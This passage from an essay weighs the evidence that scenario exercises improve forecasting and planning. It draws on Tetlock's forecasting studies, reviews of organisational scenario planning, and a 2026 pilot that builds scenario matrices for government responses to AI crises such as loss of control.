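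These gains don't contradict Tetlock's earlier experiments. The volunteers learned to use scenarios while watching for the error the Canada experts had made, and they received a score for every forecast. The tournaments are therefore evidence for a short course in thinking carefully about alternatives, but much weaker evidence for a workshop that produces eight stories without checking their probabilities.

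The questions also covered much shorter periods than those about AI, staying open for an average of 102 days. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues, covers periods closer to those in the matrix. It scores judgments that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders.

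The specialists' advantage grew when experts had to assume that Iran would get the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they had to assume a nuclear war before then. Using a matrix requires many conditional judgments like these, such as how China would behave if superintelligence were possible and hard to copy. Expertise on today's China may be useful for Worlds Five to Eight but of little use for World One, which differs more from anything that specialists have studied.

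### Evidence from organisations

A company or ministry may want better plans rather than better forecasts, but the research on planning is weaker. Roth and colleagues cite several studies in which scenario planning improved organisations' resilience, but note that other researchers call this evidence scarce. Comparisons between organisations are also hard to interpret, because a well-run company with time to think about the distant future may be more resilient whether or not it uses a scenario matrix.

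A European Environment Agency review collected 52 studies that evaluate scenario planning but reported a shortage of research on how it influences policy. Well-made scenarios can still fail because they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, or have no secure place in the organisation. Sullivan and Feldman's plan to give the job to the National Security Council addresses the last problem, but only as long as a president wants the Council to do it.

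Experiments could separate the effect of an exercise from the quality of the organisation that runs it. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue that the field urgently needs to show that its tools work, and that experiments are a good way to do it. In a reply to comments on that paper, Derbyshire and colleagues say they have run three controlled experiments related to scenario planning and will report the findings in two more papers.

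### A pilot on AI crises

The closest thing to a trial of Sullivan and Feldman's approach is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026), which examines what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI emergencies. It covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, Mengesha and colleagues chose three axes with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The axes for loss of control were whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible and whether the AI has improved itself recursively.

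This design is meant to make the bias in a set of scenarios visible. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national emergency planning, and 12 of them concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. Crossing fixed axes forces planners to include cases they might otherwise forget, although someone still has to choose the axes.

The researchers listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI model already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated how effective it would be and how much harm it would cause to others. They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules.

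Most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top almost every time. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start building these two capabilities before its officials had agreed on how cautious to be.

The exception was a rule that counts a capability only if it would change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions is useful in nearly every emergency, but it met that standard in just 4 percent of scenarios. Containing a deployed model is needed less often, yet it met the standard in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability.

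The other four rules agree partly because their definitions overlap. All four accept a capability that is at least moderately effective, and they differ in what else they require. One counts only the cases from the first rule in which the capability does little harm to others. Another applies a third rule to only the worst scenarios. The one rule that gave a different ranking is also the only one that requires the highest effectiveness rating, so the ranking changed as soon as the researchers changed the standard that the other four share.

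In the pilot, the team also rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, using its own judgment instead of a panel of experts. Rating a different 13 could have changed which capability ranked first under every rule. With about 28 scenarios, the full table would have 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, and one person giving up to five ratings per pair would have to make as many as 9,100 judgments. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the specific ranking tentative and call their numbers illustrative.

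The pilot showed that a small team can build a scenario matrix and apply several rules to it, which makes a larger study worth trying. But it did not compare the decisions of officials who were given the matrix with those of officials who had never seen it, so it is not evidence that a matrix improves decisions.

### The defence that scenarios expose assumptions

Many scenario planners would say that the forecasting experiments test the wrong thing, because scenarios exist to expose assumptions and suggest new choices, and their accuracy hardly matters. Roth and colleagues quote Wack as saying in 1982 that the purpose of the scenario system "is option creation". Wack's disruption scenario for Shell had the wrong date, but it could still prompt managers to ask what they would do if the oil stopped.

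Tetlock himself gives the defence some support. In a class published by Edge, he recommended countering hindsight bias, the tendency to forget how uncertain one used to be, by imagining how past events could have gone differently. An official who remembers doubting a forecast that came true is less likely to trust the next one completely.

The defence works for an exercise that never produces probabilities. But Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose a base case and revise the odds of each world. If officials use a matrix to guide those odds, a tendency to make vivid futures seem too likely is a fault in the method. It may be a fault even without numbers, since a minister who has spent a day imagining World One could shift money towards preparing for it without ever estimating its probability.

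An exercise can also improve people's understanding without improving their conclusions. In the study by Mandel and colleagues, analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were much better at telling which evidence was useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct ones, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. Yet their final probabilities were no more accurate. The technique gave them a poor way to combine the evidence. A matrix could similarly make officials aware of their assumptions about copying without helping them choose a better policy.

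Analysts who followed their intuition did at least as well as those who used a structured technique, although Mandel and colleagues often met intelligence trainers who assumed that any such technique must be better than intuition. Scenario exercises also take up time that senior people could spend questioning a specialist or reading the evidence.

If scenario exercises are meant to expose assumptions, their defenders should be able to say what a failed exercise would look like. Wright and colleagues say a good method should challenge what participants already think, help them design strategies that are robust to uncertainty, and end with specific actions, people responsible for them and a date for reporting back. An exercise fails by these standards if participants keep their assumptions, propose nothing they had not already considered and change no decision.

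An overlooked assumption can do great harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. A scenario exercise that led one official to ask about such a disease would have been valuable even if every participant's probability estimates were wrong. It would have failed if it never raised the question, however many pandemic scenarios it produced and however much the participants enjoyed it.

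Researchers could test the matrix on AI policy in the same way. They could give a hundred officials a proposal for tighter chip controls that depends on an unstated assumption, such as that China cannot make enough chips at home. Half would work through the eight worlds, and the other half would spend the same time discussing the proposal with a specialist. Judges who did not know which group each official was in would count how many found the assumption and how many suggested a useful alternative. A few months later, the researchers could show all the officials new evidence about Chinese chip production and see who changed their advice.

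Nobody seems to have published a test of whether scenario exercises improve judgment or planning in AI policy. Britain's health department has used AI scenarios to examine its plans, and RAND has run exercises with officials and experts, but neither effort shows what the same people would have decided without the scenarios.
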